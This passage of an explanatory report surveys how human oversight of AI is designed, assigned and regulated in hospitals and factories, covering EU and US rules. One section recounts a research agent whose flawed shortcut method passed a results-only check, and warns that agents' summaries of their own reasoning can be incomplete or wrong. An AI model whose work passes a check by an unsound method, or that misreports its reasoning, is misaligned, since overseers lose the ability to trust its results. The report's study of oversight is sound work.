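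Each level has duties before deployment and further duties after a decision has had its effects. Martinho and colleagues also want hospitals to set up AI oversight committees with the authority to evaluate fairness and audit decisions. They report that few healthcare institutions have formal AI ethics committees, auditing routines or ways to report incidents.

The model is a useful reminder that the clinician is only one of several responsible parties. A hospital could not use it to determine which manager can switch off an alert at night, because it assigns duties to kinds of organisation and profession. Its evidence is also indirect. A computer program selected the 187 studies by scoring titles and abstracts for words such as "accountability" and "oversight", so the review shows what researchers write about. Martinho and colleagues leave future research to determine how oversight committees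 and incident reporting affect accountability in practice.

A more forceful approach is to build the human decision into the process, so that the machine cannot continue without it. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, call such points "non-delegable junctures". A step is non-delegable, by their definition, if people create the standards for doing it well and handing it over would dissolve those standards. They worked this out for qualitative content analysis, a research method in which people sort passages of text into categories. Three steps stay with people:

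1. Choosing the background knowledge that the AI may consult.
2. Accepting, changing or rejecting each category that the AI suggests.
3. Discussing the finished categories with colleagues or with the people studied.

The software enforces these steps. One AI agent helps develop the categories. A separate agent applies them, and it cannot start until someone has recorded the discussion. The agents can read the approved knowledge and rules but cannot change them. Every step leaves a record of who or what acted and which version of the rules applied.

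The definition also helps sort medical decisions. Whether a scan shows a bleed is a question of fact, and a program might one day answer it better than any radiologist. How many missed bleeds a hospital should accept is a question of values, and greater accuracy would not qualify a program to answer it. A hospital could therefore keep its sepsis alert switched off until a named physician had approved the threshold and recorded why the expected number of missed cases was acceptable. The physician would then have taken responsibility for what Liu and Liu call an unclaimed decision.

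Unlike monitoring, this arrangement doesn't depend on anyone staying alert during a long shift. It can still fail if the physician signs without thinking, since the software can check only that a signature exists. It also doesn't settle who answers to a patient, although the record would make that person easier to find. Lehle and Kaesmayr present no empirical validation, and they point out that each new field needs its own analysis of which steps to reserve for humans.

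Formal authority is of little use to someone too overloaded to exercise it. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* proposes a Human Authority Index for high-risk industries, which treats human authority as something safety depends on. The index's three dimensions are decision clarity, cognitive sustainability and psychosocial safety. Roughly, these concern whether people know which decisions are theirs, whether they can keep up the mental effort, and whether uncertainty and change at work are wearing them down.

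The operators at the Toledo refinery, who faced a flood of alarms without written instructions for the drum, would probably have scored badly on decision clarity and cognitive sustainability. An assessment before the accident might have shown that they could not do what the refinery's hazard studies expected of them. But the index rests on conceptual analysis and industry-informed scenarios, so nobody yet knows whether a low score predicts accidents. If a company merged the three dimensions into one number, a good score for morale could also hide uncertainty about the right to stop work. The index does not cover the ethical grounds for intervening or who is accountable afterwards.

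### While someone is deciding

A "reflection machine" would ask clinicians questions about the answer they are about to accept, whereas most decision-support programs recommend an answer. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a 40-year-old man who had had low back pain for over a year, was taking morphine and could not work. The pain spread to both legs after he had walked 500 metres and eased when he rested.

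A Dutch decision tool compared the questionnaire answers of a patient with back pain with the outcomes of earlier patients and estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%. The surgeon discussed this with him and sent him to a pain-management programme, which did not relieve his pain. Then a physiotherapist wondered whether he had spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the space around the nerves. An MRI confirmed it, and three months after an operation he had no symptoms.

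Haselager and colleagues think a reflection machine could have raised the physiotherapist's question earlier. It would look for three things:

- the weakest evidence for the decision that the clinician has accepted
- the strongest evidence for the alternative
- missing evidence, such as a test nobody has done, that could have changed the recommendation

For this patient, it might have asked how the surgeon explained the leg pain, or whether a scan would change the plan. The surgeon would still decide, and might well keep the original plan with better reasons for it.

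The case shows that a good question can help, but a person asked it, and Haselager and colleagues knew the diagnosis when they chose the example. A machine would also need the walking symptoms in its data. When they wrote, a technical proof of concept existed, but the machine for back pain was still hypothetical. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) later set out the kinds of question such a machine could ask. They combined types of Socratic question, such as those about assumptions, reasons and alternatives, with an existing bank of questions that users ask about AI. Two medical and three educational researchers gave them feedback. Whether the questions improve decisions remains untested.

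Evidence on similar methods is mixed. Fischer and colleagues cite a study in which people were better at judging the logic of an explanation when the system phrased it as a question, such as whether a headache really means flu. In another study, showing physicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis hardly improved their accuracy but made them more confident in their final decisions. This is worrying because a confident clinician may be less willing to listen to a nurse or physiotherapist who disagrees.

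A reflection machine could also lead clinicians to abandon correct decisions, or ask so many questions that they click through them without thinking. Its questions come from clinical evidence, so a hospital that wanted it to cover ethical matters would have to add questions such as whether the patient has refused the treatment. Haselager and colleagues would optionally let the machine use the physician's reflection time and past decisions, which creates a privacy problem because a manager could use the same data to rank staff.

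Clinicians also need enough skill to answer the questions. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, draw five proposals from aviation, where automation made flying safer but left some pilots less able to fly manually:

- Clinicians regularly handle some cases without AI, and the hospital measures how well they do.
- Trainees learn to examine patients and reason independently before they use AI tools.
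- The profession agrees on what every clinician should know about AI, including how it fails.
- Teams practise in simulations where the AI is wrong, and sometimes lose the AI without warning.
- Clinicians understand what a system is doing well enough to know when to use it and when to stop.

The last proposal comes from a rule for pilots, who must always understand what the automation is doing. If they lose track, they reduce the automation step by step, or switch it off, until they understand the situation again. The rule gives an overseer a definite reason to act before anything goes wrong. The Toledo operators lacked such a rule when one problem led to another.

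There is some evidence of the problem these rules address. Ong and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower. Regular practice is feasible in principle, since the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. But the five proposals are an argument by analogy, and no hospital has tested them together.

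The analogy is weakest on authority. Ong and colleagues describe the clinician as the "pilot-in-command", accountable for overall judgement, though they accept that accountability cannot rest with clinicians alone. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot, but a ward nurse usually can't disconnect a hospital's sepsis alert. In Nevada, Adam Hart had to defy a charge nurse's instruction when he refused to give fluids. The pilot's rule also depends on people noticing when they have lost track. Automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use them, but a language model can give a fluent wrong answer with no such warning, and the clinician may feel they understand it perfectly.

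None of these methods specifies which harms or injustices an overseer should look for. Moral exercises are meant to develop that judgement through group practice. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) reports on three pilots run between June and December 2024. Participants read about an AI system, wrote down risks and recommendations, and chose the ones they considered most important. They then sat in a circle and read their choices aloud without explaining them, while the others took notes. Afterwards, each person picked a recommendation someone else had made. In the longest session, small groups then agreed on a shortlist.

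| Participants | Length | System discussed | Some results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 employees of an Italian digital services company | 4 hours | The company's own AI assistant for searching internal documents | Strong agreement that a committee from several disciplines should monitor quality |
| 20 people at an AI ethics workshop in Germany | 90 minutes | An invented AI tutor | Calls to involve vulnerable students and to set up a student–teacher committee |
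| 15 students at a German university | 90 minutes | An invented AI adviser for students | Priority for privacy and transparency, with humans still available |

The company used a report of the session when developing its assistant. Employees rated the exercise an average of 4.2 out of 5 for stimulating ethical reflection and 4.8 for usefulness. The workshop participants tended to rely on stock phrases such as "human in the loop", perhaps because the invented tutor did not affect their own work. This suggests that a hospital should base the exercise on its own alert and run it with the nurses who receive that alert.

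Of the mechanisms discussed here, moral exercises are the most direct way to identify which ethical matters a reviewer should judge. However, Crafa and Scantamburlo moderated the sessions themselves and did not measure whether anyone later oversaw a system better. Group discussion can also exclude unusual concerns. One student would have put sustainability first, but the group settled on worries that more people shared, such as privacy. A list of concerns also has little effect until a manager adopts it and gives someone the power to act on it.

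*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* describes a three-month study in which eight university tutors read conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on anything the assistant should have done differently. After about two months, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them, share them with one another and send messages to students. They also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions to reflect that feedback.

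The tutors liked the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. But they didn't know whether their comments made any difference, and the researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once. The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One noticed that they had seen a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another.

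The researchers conclude that a screen can display a standard or reveal where overseers disagree, but cannot supply the standard. Somebody has to choose it and take responsibility for the choice. The study is small, the tutors had only about three weeks with the new screen, and nobody measured how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Still, the conclusion applies readily to a hospital, where adding an "object" button will not help much if a nurse doesn't know whether unfairness is a reason to object.

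### After something has gone wrong

If a nurse dismisses an alert and the patient does not get antibiotics, an investigator needs to know more than when the nurse clicked. A good log would also record what the program displayed, which threshold was in force, why the nurse dismissed the alert, and how many patients and other alerts the nurse had at the time. Without that record of workload, the log could help make the nurse a moral crumple zone.

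Winfield and Jirotka propose an "ethical black box" for robots and other autonomous systems, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the machine's internal state. They want the recorders to follow certified, industry-wide specifications, probably with a different standard for each field, such as drones or driverless vehicles. If a factory robot hit a worker's arm, the recorder could show whether a sensor had detected the arm before the collision and what speed limit applied.

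Winfield and Jirotka expect the robot's data recorder to help investigators greatly, though it would not guarantee that they find the cause. A neural network's decision may remain unexplained even when every input and output is recorded. Someone independent also needs to examine the data. People trust air accident investigations partly because they see them as impartial, and an injured worker would gain little from a recorder whose data the employer could keep secret. If the recorder stored video of everyone near the robot, it could become another tool for monitoring workers, so its specification should limit who may use the data and for what.

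An audit can reveal patterns across many events, while a log helps to explain a single one. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines an ethics-based audit as a structured process that compares past or present behaviour with relevant principles or norms, and distinguishes three kinds. For a sepsis alert, a functionality audit would examine the rationale for its decisions, a code audit would review the program, and an impact audit would look at its effects, such as whether it misses more cases among older patients or leads to unneeded antibiotics.

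The impact audit is probably the most useful for ethical oversight. According to research that Mökander and colleagues cite, most serious errors in such systems come from flawed requirements, so an auditor who read only the code might find that it correctly implemented a flawed specification. They also insist that auditors be independent of the normal chain of command, even if they work for the same organisation.

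An audit depends heavily on the principles it starts from. An organisation may write its own principles, and Mökander and colleagues warn of "ethics shopping", in which it picks those that justify what it already does. A warehouse that left fairness off its list could pass an audit while the same two workers lifted all the heavy loads. Even after a good audit, managers must still decide how to act, so the report should go to someone who can suspend the system and has to reply by a set date.

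Often an investigation starts only if a member of staff reports a problem. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, recommend that organisations decide in advance what counts as an incident, how people report it, and who can demand disclosure or an independent review. They would make access to the relevant logs a condition of adopting a system, so that a hospital doesn't have to rely on the vendor's goodwill after an accident. Their broad definition of an incident includes unauthorised use of software tools and results that a system reached by an unacceptable method, even if no one was harmed. A hospital with a similar definition would also hear of refusals like Hart's, which leave no injury to report.

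People must also feel safe raising ethical concerns. Winfield and Jirotka recommend a whistleblowing procedure that lets employees do so, in confidence if necessary, without fear of displeasing a manager. This would suit the warehouse workers with the heavy loads, who may see a pattern of unfairness long before an accident.

These proposals focus much more on finding the cause of harm than on remedying it, a gap that El Arab and colleagues also found in nursing research. The person accountable for a system should at least be able to give the injured person an explanation, arrange further treatment and start a compensation claim, because without any of these powers the accountability is only nominal.

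### A one-page record for an alert and a robot

An organisation could combine the simplest parts of these mechanisms in a one-page responsibility record. The first example below, for an invented hospital, extends the explicit sepsis alert policy in description A above. The second, for an invented factory, covers a robot arm that passes parts to a worker at a shared bench.

| | Sepsis alert | Robot at a shared bench |
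|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | Starting standard sepsis treatment after an alert | How the arm moves near the worker, and how fast the two work |
| Reviewer | The nurse assigned to the patient, within 15 minutes | The worker at the bench, throughout the shift |
| Grounds for intervening | The treatment could injure this patient, or the patient has refused it | Someone could get hurt, the pace is too fast, or one person keeps getting the heavy parts |
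| Power over this case | Hold the order and call the physician on duty, who decides | Stop the arm or slow it down; the shift manager restarts it after checking the cause |
| Power over the system | The head of emergency medicine can suspend the alert or change its threshold | The site safety engineer can shut the robot down and order new limits from the integrator |
| Problems the reviewer cannot see | A sepsis physician checks missed cases every two weeks and compares groups of patients | The safety engineer and a workers' representative check pace, stops and heavy loads every month |
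| Log | What the alert displayed, threshold version, response and reason, number of patients per nurse | Speed, sensor readings, stops and reasons, version of the settings |
| Person who answers | The medical director explains what happened and arranges a remedy | The plant manager explains what happened and arranges a remedy |

The best way to check a record is to try it on difficult cases. For example, if the program misses a case of sepsis, the nurse has nothing to review. The fortnightly check should find the case, but too late for that patient, and the medical director answers to the family. The record therefore needs a line for problems that the reviewer cannot see.

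The difficult case for the robot is a worker who slows the arm because the pace is exhausting. The factory would have to promise not to count the lost output against that worker, or few people would use their power to slow it. If the integrator set a dangerous speed, the plant manager still answers to the injured worker, who should not have to find out which firm configured the arm. The company can pursue the integrator separately.

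The record names roles, so it stays valid when staff change, but each shift needs a list of who fills them. Both records would count as explicit under the four questions, at least for the matters they list. Nobody has trialled either record, and filling one in would not show that the reviewer can do the job. The hospital could add some wrong alerts to a training simulation and count how many orders the nurses hold. If nobody at the factory had slowed the robot in a year, the safety engineer would need to find out whether the pace was comfortable or the workers were afraid to touch the controls.

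### When the system takes many steps

Both records deal with decisions that someone could list in advance. An AI agent is harder to cover because a user gives it a goal, and it plans the steps and carries them out with other software. Passi and Singh call the space between the request and the agent's actions the "goal-plan-execution gap". A person who approves the goal has not approved the steps, and may not know what they will be.

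Researchers in a computational biology laboratory tested how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average those. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and would have passed a check of the result alone. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined the agent's method.

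A hospital agent could make the same kind of error. Suppose it prepares a patient's discharge and reports a normal potassium level copied from yesterday's test. If today's level happens to be the same, the nurse who checks the report against the latest result will find nothing wrong. But if the agent does this again for a patient whose level has changed, it will report the wrong figure.

Checking every step of an agent's work is often impractical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents, leaving a log of 7,230 words. An agent's summary of its own reasoning cannot replace these checks, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

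The responsibility record would therefore have to change in several places:

- *Decision covered.* The record lists which files, accounts and tools the agent may use, how much it may spend, and which actions it may never take.
- *Reviewer.* The user checks the work at set points, a team reviews samples of complete runs, and the organisation audits the whole arrangement.
- *Grounds for intervening.* An unacceptable method is a reason to stop the agent, even if the result looks right.
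- *Stopping power.* Named people can halt the agent, withdraw its passwords and access rights, and demand that it repeat the work.
- *Log.* Each part of the result links to the steps that produced it, so that a reviewer can check one figure without reading everything.
- *Person who answers.* This is someone in the organisation that deployed the agent, with a claim on the developer for records and repairs. The user who typed the request may have seen very little of what followed.

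Most of these changes follow recommendations by Passi and Singh, who want developers and deployers to share the work of oversight. Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, with no patients or factory workers, and they have not tested whether the recommendations prevent harm. In a small experiment at the laboratory, an agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with brief ones, but was more expensive to run. Detailed instructions also took up the scientists' time, which the agent was supposed to save.

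The hardest choice is which actions the agent must wait for a person to approve. If a nurse has to approve all 40 steps of a discharge, she will probably soon approve them without reading. If she approves only the final letter, the agent may already have cancelled a scan or changed a prescription. A sensible compromise is to let the agent gather records and draft the letter by itself, but make it wait for approval before any action that could affect the patient and would be hard to undo. The hospital has to list these actions before the agent starts, and the person who signs the list should be responsible if an action is missing.

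## What do law and professional rules require?

Organisations that write a responsibility record today do so mostly by choice. The European Union has adopted a general duty to supervise high-risk AI, but it doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Meanwhile, hospitals and factories follow older rules on medical devices, machinery, employment and professional conduct. These rules settle some of the four questions about oversight and leave the rest to each organisation.

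### Designing oversight and assigning it

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes managing workers and triaging emergency patients. Or it may be a product, or part of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under another EU law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the second route covers most medical devices that use AI, but not the low-risk ones that manufacturers may certify themselves.

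The Act then divides the work of oversight. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, applies to the provider, usually the developer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and so reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
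- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

*Article 26*, on the same European Commission website, sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital or employer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

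For a sepsis alert, the developer would have to let the nurse disregard a recommendation, and the hospital would have to choose a nurse with the authority to do so. A hospital that told its nurses to follow every alert, as Adam Hart's charge nurse did in Nevada, would find that instruction hard to reconcile with Article 26.

The articles leave much for the hospital to work out. Fundamental rights include dignity and freedom from discrimination, so the ethical grounds for intervening are broad, but a nurse still has to know what discrimination by a sepsis alert would look like. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that the Act mentions fairness only five times and never defines it in the binding text. They also object that it has no provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole or on how long human oversight should last.

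Organisations may also comply only on paper. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26. Such a chart might identify the head of radiology, but it would not show whether she understands the program or has time to supervise it.

The Act only partly settles who is accountable after harm. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role, but this right does not provide compensation. It covers uses listed in Annex III, so a patient harmed by an ordinary diagnostic device may not have it.

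### Postponed dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also set dates for machinery. The main dates for clinics and factories, including two from other laws, are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The revised Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after that date |
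| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices; AI requirements for machinery |

Many systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules even after these dates. If a company put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a private hospital could buy a program in 2030 that does not have to meet Article 14 because the developer sold the first copy in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

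The European Union also told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where other product laws already give equivalent protection. Providers of those products could then be exempt from particular duties, possibly including those in Article 14. The Commission may not limit the deployer's duties in Article 26 in this way.

A separate change weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need competence and training under Article 26.

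### The clinician's role in device law

EU medical-device law already requires manufacturers to make their products safe, including when users make foreseeable mistakes. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) treats human oversight as one way to manage risk in its guidance on how this law fits with the AI Act. Manufacturers should first reduce risk through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and then give users safety information. A manufacturer therefore can't make up for a badly designed program by printing "a clinician must check every result" in the manual.

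The guidance also describes a case in which human intervention would be dangerous. Stopping a highly autonomous surgical robot in the middle of a critical step could leave the patient at risk, so MDCG thinks the software should not allow intervention at that point. This is compatible with Article 14, which requires a stop in a "safe state", but it limits what an overseeing surgeon can do, and the manufacturer has to decide beforehand which steps nobody may interrupt.

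A pending proposal could reduce the AI Act's role in hospitals by moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's Annex I. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then apply only where a further Commission act imposed them. The Council of the European Union reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

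In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program can depend on what the clinician is supposed to do with it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as an electrocardiogram's waveform.
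2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a healthcare professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation.

A program that drafts a radiology summary from the radiologist's own findings can therefore avoid regulation as a device, provided that the radiologist reviews and finalises the draft. If the program also analyses the scan, it remains a device. The FDA also considers urgency. It does not intend to enforce device rules against certain programs that predict a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but it would regulate a similar program that predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The San Diego sepsis alert predicted sepsis only four hours ahead, so a commercial version would probably be a device.

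Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that automation bias now comes under the fourth condition. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. The Review also warns that "time-critical" could describe many situations in healthcare.

These conditions concern what the developer intends and makes possible, so they do not guarantee that a clinician has time for an independent review. A program could display all the reasons for a recommendation to a doctor who has 15 seconds to read them. Patients depend more on the clinician's review when the FDA checks a program less, yet the guidance does not require a hospital to assign anyone to do that review. The guidance is non-binding, although the four conditions come from a statute.

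### Decisions reserved for licensed professionals

Some US states specify more directly who must decide. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) lets health insurers deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity only if a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, makes the decision. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) explains that this professional must decide each patient's case individually.

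The restriction covers refusals and changes but not approvals, which makes sense if the main danger is that a program will wrongly deny care and save the insurer money. The restriction also makes the professional a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms. A physician who signed a hundred denials without opening the records would not have made individual determinations. Insurers must also meet requirements on non-discrimination and auditing, according to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024).

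Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supplementary work, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. They remain fully responsible for the AI's outputs and use.

The Illinois law is unusually clear about who is responsible for a mistake, which helps a patient who wants an explanation. But it could be unfair to a therapist whose clinic chose the software and set the workload. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the principle that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority. By that principle, the clinic ought to let the therapist refuse the tool.

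### What professional bodies ask of physicians

The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) holds that people should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. It recommends human supervision at points before and after an algorithm is used, and ways for people to question decisions and obtain redress. The guidance is broad enough for hospitals in very different countries, but each government or hospital has to decide who will supervise and who will provide redress.

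In a 2021 statement on AI decision support, the German Medical Association's Central Ethics Commission said physicians must have the necessary digital skills, check whether recommendations are plausible and take responsibility for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment. The commission expects institutions to choose the systems and prepare their staff.

Ziethmann, Elia and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems at the Intersection of Technology and Ethics*, criticise the statement as vague about accountability. They matched each duty it mentions to the person or body responsible and found that it assigns nobody to maintain and protect the systems, inspect and audit them, or research explainability and discrimination. The statement also uses "manufacturer" for people who do very different work, such as collecting data, training the model and controlling quality.

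The criticism still matters, even though the AI Act, adopted later, gives providers some of the missing duties. The physician's duties are definite while many of the others are assigned to no one, so the physician would be the easiest person to blame after an error. In the statement's defense, a medical association has authority over physicians but not over software companies, and a national statement cannot name people in each hospital.

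Ziethmann and colleagues would assign maintenance to manufacturers and ask, at every stage of a system's life, who is responsible for what and by which criteria. They also conclude that physicians must be legally accountable for the system's use when treatment goes wrong, because responsibility can't pass to the system. This does not follow, since the hospital or the manufacturer could be responsible, alone or together with the physician.

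### Learning machines in the workplace

The EU has removed the AI Act's high-risk requirements from AI safety functions in machines and will put equivalent requirements into machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes this as a reorganisation of the duties, whose effect will depend on rules the Commission still has to write.

The Machinery Regulation itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Some of its requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which means that learning can change how they act:

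- The machine must not go beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

An outside body must assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse vehicles, must also have a supervisory function. This function warns a human supervisor of dangerous situations and lets them stop the machine remotely or send it to a safe position. The machine must not run when the function is inactive.

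These rules make one kind of oversight fairly explicit by providing for a supervisor, a danger to look for and a power to stop. But they bind manufacturers and concern injury. The European Union has told the Commission to carry over the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight, by 2 August 2028. The list of articles to carry over omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with authority. Factories will therefore receive machines that someone can oversee, but the factory's duty to choose that person and give them authority will have to come from workplace law.

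Standards such as ISO 10218 provide the technical detail. A machine that complies with a standard officially recognised by the EU is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, though an authority can still show otherwise. In September 2026, the European Commission was still amending the list of standards under the old directive through *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). EUROGIP reports that recognised standards on AI under the new regulation are not yet available.

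A 1989 EU directive on health and safety at work sets out the employer's basic duty to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work. Employers must also adapt the work to the individual, partly to reduce monotony and work at a fixed pace. Workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger must not suffer any disadvantage for it. This could protect a worker who steps away from a robot arm that is about to hit them, but a worker would have a weaker basis for stopping an arm because working with it is exhausting.

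A program that sets the pace of work may not be a safety component. The European Union has narrowed that term to exclude software that only optimises performance, unless its failure would endanger people or property. However, Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal characteristics, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. From December 2027, if a warehouse program gave the heaviest loads to the same two people because of their past output, the employer would have to assign a competent person to oversee it.

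### Who pays?

A duty to oversee a machine does not settle who compensates an injured person. Corrêa and colleagues note that the AI Act does not directly regulate liability, though the duties it assigns will affect who is accountable. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that, when harm occurs, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions.

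The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 governs compensation for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale, for instance through an update or through learning that remains under its control.

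Suppose a defective sepsis program fails to flag a patient and the nurse also overlooks the symptoms. The nurse's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The hospital may also be liable under national negligence rules, and it and the manufacturer may then dispute how to share the cost. The directive thus gives some protection against making the nurse a moral crumple zone, at least for compensation.

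A worker who shares a bench with a robot is in a weaker position, because the worker may be both the overseer and the injured person. The directive allows a reduction in the manufacturer's liability if the injured person was partly at fault, so a manufacturer could argue that a worker hurt by a defective robot arm should have pressed the stop button. Whether it was reasonable to expect this would depend on how much warning and training the worker had.

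The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and certain damage to property and data. Discrimination or loss of privacy alone is not grounds for a claim. The warehouse workers with the heavy loads could claim if a defect injured their backs, but they would need employment or equality law to complain of unfairness. The Commission proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

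### The four questions applied to the rules

The table shows what each set of rules provides. "Local" means that the hospital, factory or national law has to supply the answer.

| Rules | Who reviews? | What ethical matters? | When, and with what power? | Who answers after harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people whom the deployer assigns | Health, safety, fundamental rights | During use; override or stop | Local, apart from some explanations by the deployer |
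| FDA guidance | A healthcare professional | Local | Before relying on a recommendation | Local |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed professional | Whether the patient needs the care | Before a denial; makes the decision | Local |
| Illinois therapy law | A licensed professional | Local | Before using a treatment plan; approves it | The professional |
| WHO guidance | People at points of supervision | Autonomy, safety, equity and others | Before and after the algorithm; power is local | Calls for redress; local |
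| German Medical Association | The physician | Local | Throughout diagnosis and treatment | The physician; other duties unassigned |
| Machinery Regulation | A supervisor, for autonomous mobile machines | Injury | During operation; stop or move to safety | Local |
| Product Liability Directive | Nobody | None | None | The manufacturer and certain other suppliers, by paying |

The AI Act comes closest to a full set of answers, but a hospital whose policy said only "we comply with the AI Act" would still have implicit oversight, because the policy would not identify the reviewer or the person who explains a death to the family. The Product Liability Directive can identify who pays even when nobody supervised the machine.

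The rules also leave gaps when combined. A hospital could have a reviewer under Article 26 and compensation from the manufacturer, but still have nobody responsible for investigating the error and arranging further treatment.

### Does every system need a human overseer?

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that every AI system needs oversight but that a person is not always the best overseer. A tired or badly managed operator may be less predictable than a program with fixed limits. If a machine is faster, cheaper, more reliable and more precise at a particular supervisory task, it should do that task. Salgado-Criado adds that society can hold people accountable without making them decide each case. When an elevator injures its passengers, the manufacturer or the maintenance company may be responsible, although no human approved that trip.

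The elevator example is a good answer to anyone who wants a human in the loop only to have someone to blame, but it is less convincing as a model for a hospital ward. An elevator has a narrow task and a well-understood safety standard, while a sepsis program affects patients whose wishes and circumstances may not be in its data.

Corrêa and colleagues give three reasons for keeping people involved. Humans may catch errors and bias, they can bear moral responsibility, and they can respond with empathy. To illustrate empathy, Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher who gives a struggling student extra time after learning that the student is caring for siblings. A fixed rule would have penalised the student. A nurse who discovers that a patient has refused a treatment can respond with similar attention to the patient's circumstances. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge the objections to the first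 reason, which is the weakest of the three unless someone has tested whether the people involved catch errors and bias.

The two sides agree about some machines. Corrêa and colleagues prefer technological oversight where the volume of data and the required accuracy are far beyond human ability, as in monitoring electricity distribution. Salgado-Criado's position takes people out of some routine checks, but he expects deployers to set the acceptable limits that the automated overseer applies to measures such as fairness, and to keep reassessing those limits.

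The EU AI Act gives organisations some flexibility in how they oversee AI systems. Article 14 requires oversight of a high-risk system to suit its risks, autonomy and context, so a person does not have to approve every output. However, "natural persons" must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. A hospital could let a second program monitor the first and alert a nurse, but Article 26 would still require the hospital to assign oversight to a person, such as that nurse.
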